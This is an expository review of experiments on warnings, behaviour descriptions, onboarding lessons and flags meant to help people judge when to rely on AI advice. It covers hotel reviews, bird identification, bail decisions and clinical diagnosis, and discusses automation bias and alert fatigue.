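Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, came closest to testing the disclosure of a blind spot. A behaviour description is a statement shown to the end user about how an AI performs on a named kind of case. They recruited 225 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and excluded 16 for inattention or very low accuracy.

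Each participant judged whether 30 hotel reviews were genuine, named what 30 satellite images showed, or identified 30 birds. For each task, a third of the participants worked alone, a third saw an AI's answer to every item, and a third saw both the AI's answers and behaviour descriptions. The researchers used a mock-up AI so they could control its errors. It was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, but on only 2 of 5 items in one weak group and 1 of 5 in another.

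| Task | Weak group, AI 40% accurate | Weak group, AI 20% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | Fewer than 50 words | More than three exclamation marks |
| Satellite images | Clouds and glaciers | Meadows and golf courses |
| Birds | Two kinds of wren | Two kinds of woodpecker |

When an item belonged to a weak group, people in the third condition read a sentence such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". The researchers told everyone who had the AI that it was 90% accurate overall, though it was right on only 73% of these 30 items.

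On the flagged items, the descriptions made a significant difference for only one of the six weak groups, the woodpeckers. People who saw just the AI's answer did worse on woodpeckers than people who worked alone, so the AI's answers were causing avoidable mistakes. Adding the description removed this disadvantage.

On the unflagged items, people with the AI did better than people without it in all three tasks. For hotel reviews, the gain was about 14 percentage points with the AI alone and about 21 when people also had the descriptions. Cabrera and colleagues conclude that descriptions help both because people correct the AI where they know it is weak and because they rely on it more everywhere else. The researchers suggest that an AI seems more dependable when its errors fall into a few predictable categories.

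The evidence for both mechanisms is fairly weak. Overall accuracy with descriptions was significantly higher than with no AI for reviews (by 6 to 22 points) and birds (by 0 to 16), but it was not significantly higher than with the AI alone in any task. With about 23 people in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

The descriptions had no significant effect on overall accuracy for satellite images, because people were already right about 90% of the time and spotted the AI's mistakes without help. The review task had the opposite problem. People working alone were right only 56% of the time, so someone who learned that the AI was probably wrong about a review still had little idea whether it was genuine. But there were only two possible answers, so a person who always chose the opposite of an answer that is 20% accurate would be right 80% of the time. The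 participants evidently didn't do this consistently, and including that instruction in the description might have worked better.

Cabrera and colleagues wrote their descriptions according to three rules:

- **Actionable:** the description should help people decide whether to override the AI and what to do instead.
- **Simple:** it should be short and easy to remember.
- **Significant:** it should cover only behaviour that is common or has serious consequences.

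The rules come from earlier research. The experiment didn't compare descriptions that followed them with descriptions that broke them, although the results of the review task suggest that the first rule matters.

The second mechanism is relevant to the worry that listing known gaps makes people careless about everything else. The descriptions may well have made people less careful with the unflagged items, but this helped because the AI was 95% accurate on them. The researchers could disclose every weak group because they had created them, but a real developer can't be sure of disclosing them all. If the AI had also had an undisclosed weak group, relying on it more there would have caused more mistakes. An experiment that disclosed one weak group and concealed another could measure this harm.

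### Lessons before the work begins

People who saw behaviour descriptions improved as they worked through the tasks, by about 0.6 percentage points per item in the review task and 0.3 in the bird task. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) tried to give people this kind of practice before they started.

Their method, IntegrAI, looks for groups of similar cases, called regions, in which people rely on the AI too much or too little. It needs examples for which the researchers know the right answer, the AI's answer, a person's answer without the AI, and whether a person who had the AI used its answer. As in the automated discovery methods described earlier, a network turns each example into a vector. A region consists of all the examples within a certain distance of a central point:

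‖w ∘ ((e, a) − c)‖ < γ

Here e is the example's vector, a is the AI's output, c is the centre and γ is the radius. The weights w, which multiply the components one by one, set how much each of them counts. The program looks for the region where people would gain most by following a single rule, either "use the AI" or "ignore the AI":

gain = Σ (loss with people's present habits − loss with the rule)

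The sum covers every example in the region, and the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a right answer. If people already allow for one of the AI's weaknesses, a rule about it produces no gain, so the program leaves it out. A developer could use the same test to decide which blind spots most need a warning.

A language model then describes the region in words, based on 15 examples from inside it and five from outside. The program finds the outside example that fits the description best and the inside example that fits it worst, and adds both to the list, which the language model uses to improve the description. In one case, the first description was of a highway at night. The program found a busy city street at night that fitted this description but was outside the region, and the final description specified an uncongested highway.

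The program's regions may not be very accurate. When the researchers planted regions in a set of road photographs, the program's regions matched them hardly better than chance (0.02, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

In the lessons, people tried an example from each region and learned whether they and the AI had been right. They then saw the description, the rule and more examples, and later repeated the lessons they had got wrong. The researchers tested this on online workers. In one experiment, with about 50 people in each condition, the workers had to say whether a blurred road photograph contained a traffic light. Another experiment used multiple-choice exam questions, with answers and short explanations from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model.

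| Condition | Road photographs | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with the AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with the AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| The same, with advice during the task | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| People with the AI and advice, no lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |

On the road photographs, lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 points, which was only just statistically significant (p = 0.042). People also decided faster, in 5.9 seconds instead of 7.8. People who took a simpler course based on regions from Domino, one of the discovery methods described earlier, were 80.4% accurate. The gap between the two courses could easily be due to chance.

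The lessons made no difference on the exam questions, and Mozannar and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, GPT-3.5 was about 20 points better than the participants, so following it was usually the right choice anyway. On the road photographs, people and the AI were about equally good, so knowing which of them was right about a given picture mattered more. Second, GPT-3.5's explanations often described the answer as uncertain, so participants already had a warning about those questions.

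During the task, advice appeared beside the AI's answer whenever an item fell into one of the regions. This advice brought no clear benefit in either experiment. On the exam questions, people who got the advice without lessons were about five points less accurate than people with the AI alone and took six seconds longer per question. The difference in accuracy was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

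Everyone who worked with the AI first read a short card about it, much like a model card. The card for the road photographs included the AI's accuracy on subgroups, such as 90% on photographs with more than five traffic lights but only 62% on those with one to four. People who had the card but no lessons did no better with the AI than people working alone. No group used the AI without the card, so the experiment can't show whether the card helped. But this warning was useless, because people had to decide whether a photograph contained any traffic lights before they could count them.

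### "20% wrong" and "80% correct"

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested messages that are much easier to produce because they don't name a weakness. In three experiments, people diagnosed an imaginary disease by judging whether a tissue sample had more dark cells or more light ones. An AI gave advice on the first 60 samples and was wrong on ten, all of the same type, such as samples with 40% dark cells. People then judged 25 more samples without the AI, to test whether they would repeat its mistakes.

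In the first experiment, some of the 175 university students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and the rest got no figure. The second and third experiments, with 198 and 243 online participants, used a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. The table shows how often people misclassified the type of sample on which the AI was always wrong.

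| Experiment | Message | Errors with the AI | Errors after it was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | None | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | None | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | None | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning, but never any AI | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute recommend that developers state the error rate instead of the accuracy. The pattern in the first experiment supports this, but the difference between the two wordings was far from significant. Students who read "20% wrong" did significantly better than those who got no figure, but only in the second half of the assisted phase. Stating the error rate takes no extra effort, so developers might as well do it, but it is likely to help little. The students who got no figure estimated the AI's error rate most accurately, at 22%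 compared with the true 17%, yet still followed its bad advice most often.

The same general warning cut errors by almost half in the second experiment but hardly at all during the assisted phase of the third. It may still have made people less likely to carry the AI's bias into their own later decisions. After the AI was turned off in the third experiment, unwarned people did significantly worse than people who had never had it, while warned people did not. But the warned and unwarned groups didn't differ significantly from each other. The warning also didn't affect how people classified new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells in any of the experiments.

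Even with the warning, people who had the AI made eight times as many errors on these samples as people who worked alone. Across all 60 samples, people with the AI made about four errors each, compared with about two for people without it. This was an unusually harsh test because the task was so easy that the AI had little chance to help. A specific message such as "the AI is always wrong when about 60% of the cells are dark" would probably have prevented more errors, but the researchers didn't try one.

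### More detailed warnings

Adding detail to a general warning may lower trust without improving judgement. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) gave 500 American adults information about using chatbots for health questions. One group saw only the usual line, "AI can make mistakes". The others saw a series of cards describing particular risks, with examples. Average trust was 3.13 out of 5 with the usual line and 2.73 with the cards. Trust fell further when the cards described risks specific to health. But the cards did not make people significantly more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. The study measured attitudes, not mistakes, and one can change without the other. In the experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, for instance, the descriptions had no significant effect on how much people said they trusted the AI.

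Wisconsin's Supreme Court allows machine advice in the courtroom only with a series of warnings. *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations* (Engel and Grgić-Hlača, 2021) tested whether these warnings affect bail decisions. According to Max Planck Law's summary, 878 Americans with jury experience considered 50 past cases and decided whether to grant bail. The warnings changed their estimates of how likely a defendant was to reoffend, but not their bail decisions. Plainer language made no difference, and neither did telling people that the predictions were not very accurate.

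Participants followed the advice less only when they received strong graphic warnings together with feedback and a reward for correct answers. They then rejected the advice more often in the cases where it was closer to the truth, so the strongest warning increased under-reliance where the machine was most useful. The participants were not judges or lawyers, who might be better at telling good advice from bad.

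### Recommendations and flags

A developer can also change how the output is worded. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 438 clinicians and 516 other people. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to an imaginary crisis hotline about men in a mental health emergency. For each one, they chose whether to send medical help or call the police, with instructions to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether the man was white or Black, and whether the summary indicated that he was Muslim.

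Some participants had no AI. The others got advice from a fair language model or from one that the researchers had trained to suggest calling the police more often for Black or Muslim men. Some of them saw a recommendation, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Others saw a flag, "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence", or no flag if the model found no such risk. Of the clinicians, 169 saw biased advice without being told it was biased.

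The results are odds ratios, which compare the odds of an event in two groups. For example, if clinicians called the police on 20% of white men, an odds ratio of 1.54 would mean they called the police on about 28% of Black men in the same situation.

| Odds ratio for calling the police | No AI | Biased recommendation | Biased flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians: Black men compared with white men | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
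| Clinicians: Muslim men compared with others | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| Other people: Black men compared with white men | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Other people: Muslim men compared with others | 0.73 | 1.72 | 0.83 |

Only the ratios for biased recommendations differ significantly from 1. For Black men, the difference between the clinicians' ratios for recommendations and flags could be due to chance. The difference is much clearer in how closely clinicians followed the biased model. A recommendation to call the police almost tripled their odds of doing so (2.82), while a flag had no significant effect (0.87).

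Unlike warnings, flags don't require a developer to know where its model fails. But they also reduce the influence of good advice. With the fair model, a recommendation multiplied clinicians' odds of calling the police by 2.74, while a flag multiplied them by only 1.57. Among the other participants, flags from the fair model had no significant effect. A hospital that switched from recommendations to flags because its model was biased in one category could lose some of the model's benefit in all the others.

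### From online workers to professionals

Cabrera and colleagues point out that doctors and lawyers might notice an AI's failures more often than their participants did, or be less influenced by descriptions. Studies of radiologists who received no warning suggest that experience helps but doesn't reliably protect against an AI's errors. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The AI was right on the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it. When a later suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

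In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of bulges in the brain's arteries, false alarms from the AI reduced the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable from 63% to 23%. The share for very experienced readers stayed at 63%, though the study had only nine readers in total.

Professionals may also be more sceptical of software than of each other. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers had about twice the odds of correcting a wrong first opinion when it came from an AI rather than a person. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI (81% versus 85%) because the AI raised more false alarms.

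Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested a kind of warning on 259 clinicians from nine US states, who were asked how they would treat hospital patients with severe breathing problems. An AI scored how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. Half the clinicians saw every score. For the others, the message "the model defers to you" replaced scores that the researchers knew to be wrong and a few that were right.

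For these conditions, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without the AI and 50% of the time when they saw its scores. The message restored part of the lost accuracy. But clinicians who saw it left significantly more conditions untreated than clinicians working without AI, especially if they had never used AI in their practice. Before starting, they had all ticked a box confirming that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". Some may still have taken a missing score as a sign that the patient didn't have it. Jabbour and colleagues note that too little treatment may be more dangerous for these patients than too much.

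A warning also sends people back to their own judgement, so it helps only if their judgement is better than the AI's. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), researchers knew their model did worse on complex cases and asked 228 physicians to treat such patients. Without advice, the physicians chose the best treatment only 47% of the time. A warning not to rely on the model for complex cases would be honest, but it would not help physicians decide what to do instead.

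Other product features can work against a warning. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 physicians with a language model. When their first answer was right and the model's was wrong, they kept their own answer 92% of the time if the model gave no supporting citation, but only 35% of the time if it gave one. The questions with citations may also have differed in other ways, but the result is worrying for legal research tools, which attach a link to nearly everything.

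None of these experiments compared clinicians or lawyers who knew about a specific weakness in a real product with colleagues who didn't. The woodpecker result is the best reason to expect a benefit. The description helped when people had the skill to be right but the AI was misleading them. Specialists, like the pathologists described earlier, are often in that position.

### Warnings that appear too often

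People who see alerts constantly may begin to ignore them, which is known as alert fatigue. Cabrera and colleagues cite this as a reason to limit descriptions to significant behaviour. But their participants saw only ten warnings in about 15 minutes, too few to measure alert fatigue. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), a small study of general AI disclaimers, also leaves the effect of repeated exposure for later research.

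Fatigue is likely to be much worse in a hospital, because most warnings there will not matter. In the experiment, the AI was wrong on seven of the ten flagged items. In every 1,000 scans, the imaginary head scan program described earlier missed thin bleeds in five or six people over 65 with a head injury. Suppose such patients account for 150 of those scans. If each of their scans carried a warning, about 4% of the warnings (5.5 / 150), or one in 27, would apply to a missed thin bleed, and radiologists might reasonably stop reading them within a week.

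The hospital doesn't have to show the warning to anyone, though. It can move these scans up the reading list instead.

### What an organisation can do that a participant could not

The participants in these experiments had to work with the AI, but an organisation can switch it off for some cases. The third experiment by Vicente and Matute roughly indicates how much that could help. The AI did a lot of harm on samples with 60% dark cells, but it seems to have helped on those with 40%, where people's error rate was 13% without the AI and 5% with the AI and a warning.

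| Arrangement | Errors per person in 60 samples |
|---|---|
| AI on every sample, with a general warning | about 4 |
| No AI | about 2 |
| AI on every sample except those with 60% dark cells | about 1 |

The last row is a calculation from the other two groups' results. The researchers did not test it. The calculation assumes that someone can recognise a case in the weak category before the AI answers, which is realistic when the category is based on a patient's age but not when it is the diagnosis itself.

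The results from Jabbour and colleagues are also a reason for caution, since clinicians who knew that the AI had withheld a score did not behave like clinicians without an AI. They could still see the AI's scores for the patient's other possible conditions, so handling a whole category of patients without AI might avoid the problem. A hospital could test this on a few wards by counting both the patients who go untreated and those who get treatment they don't need.
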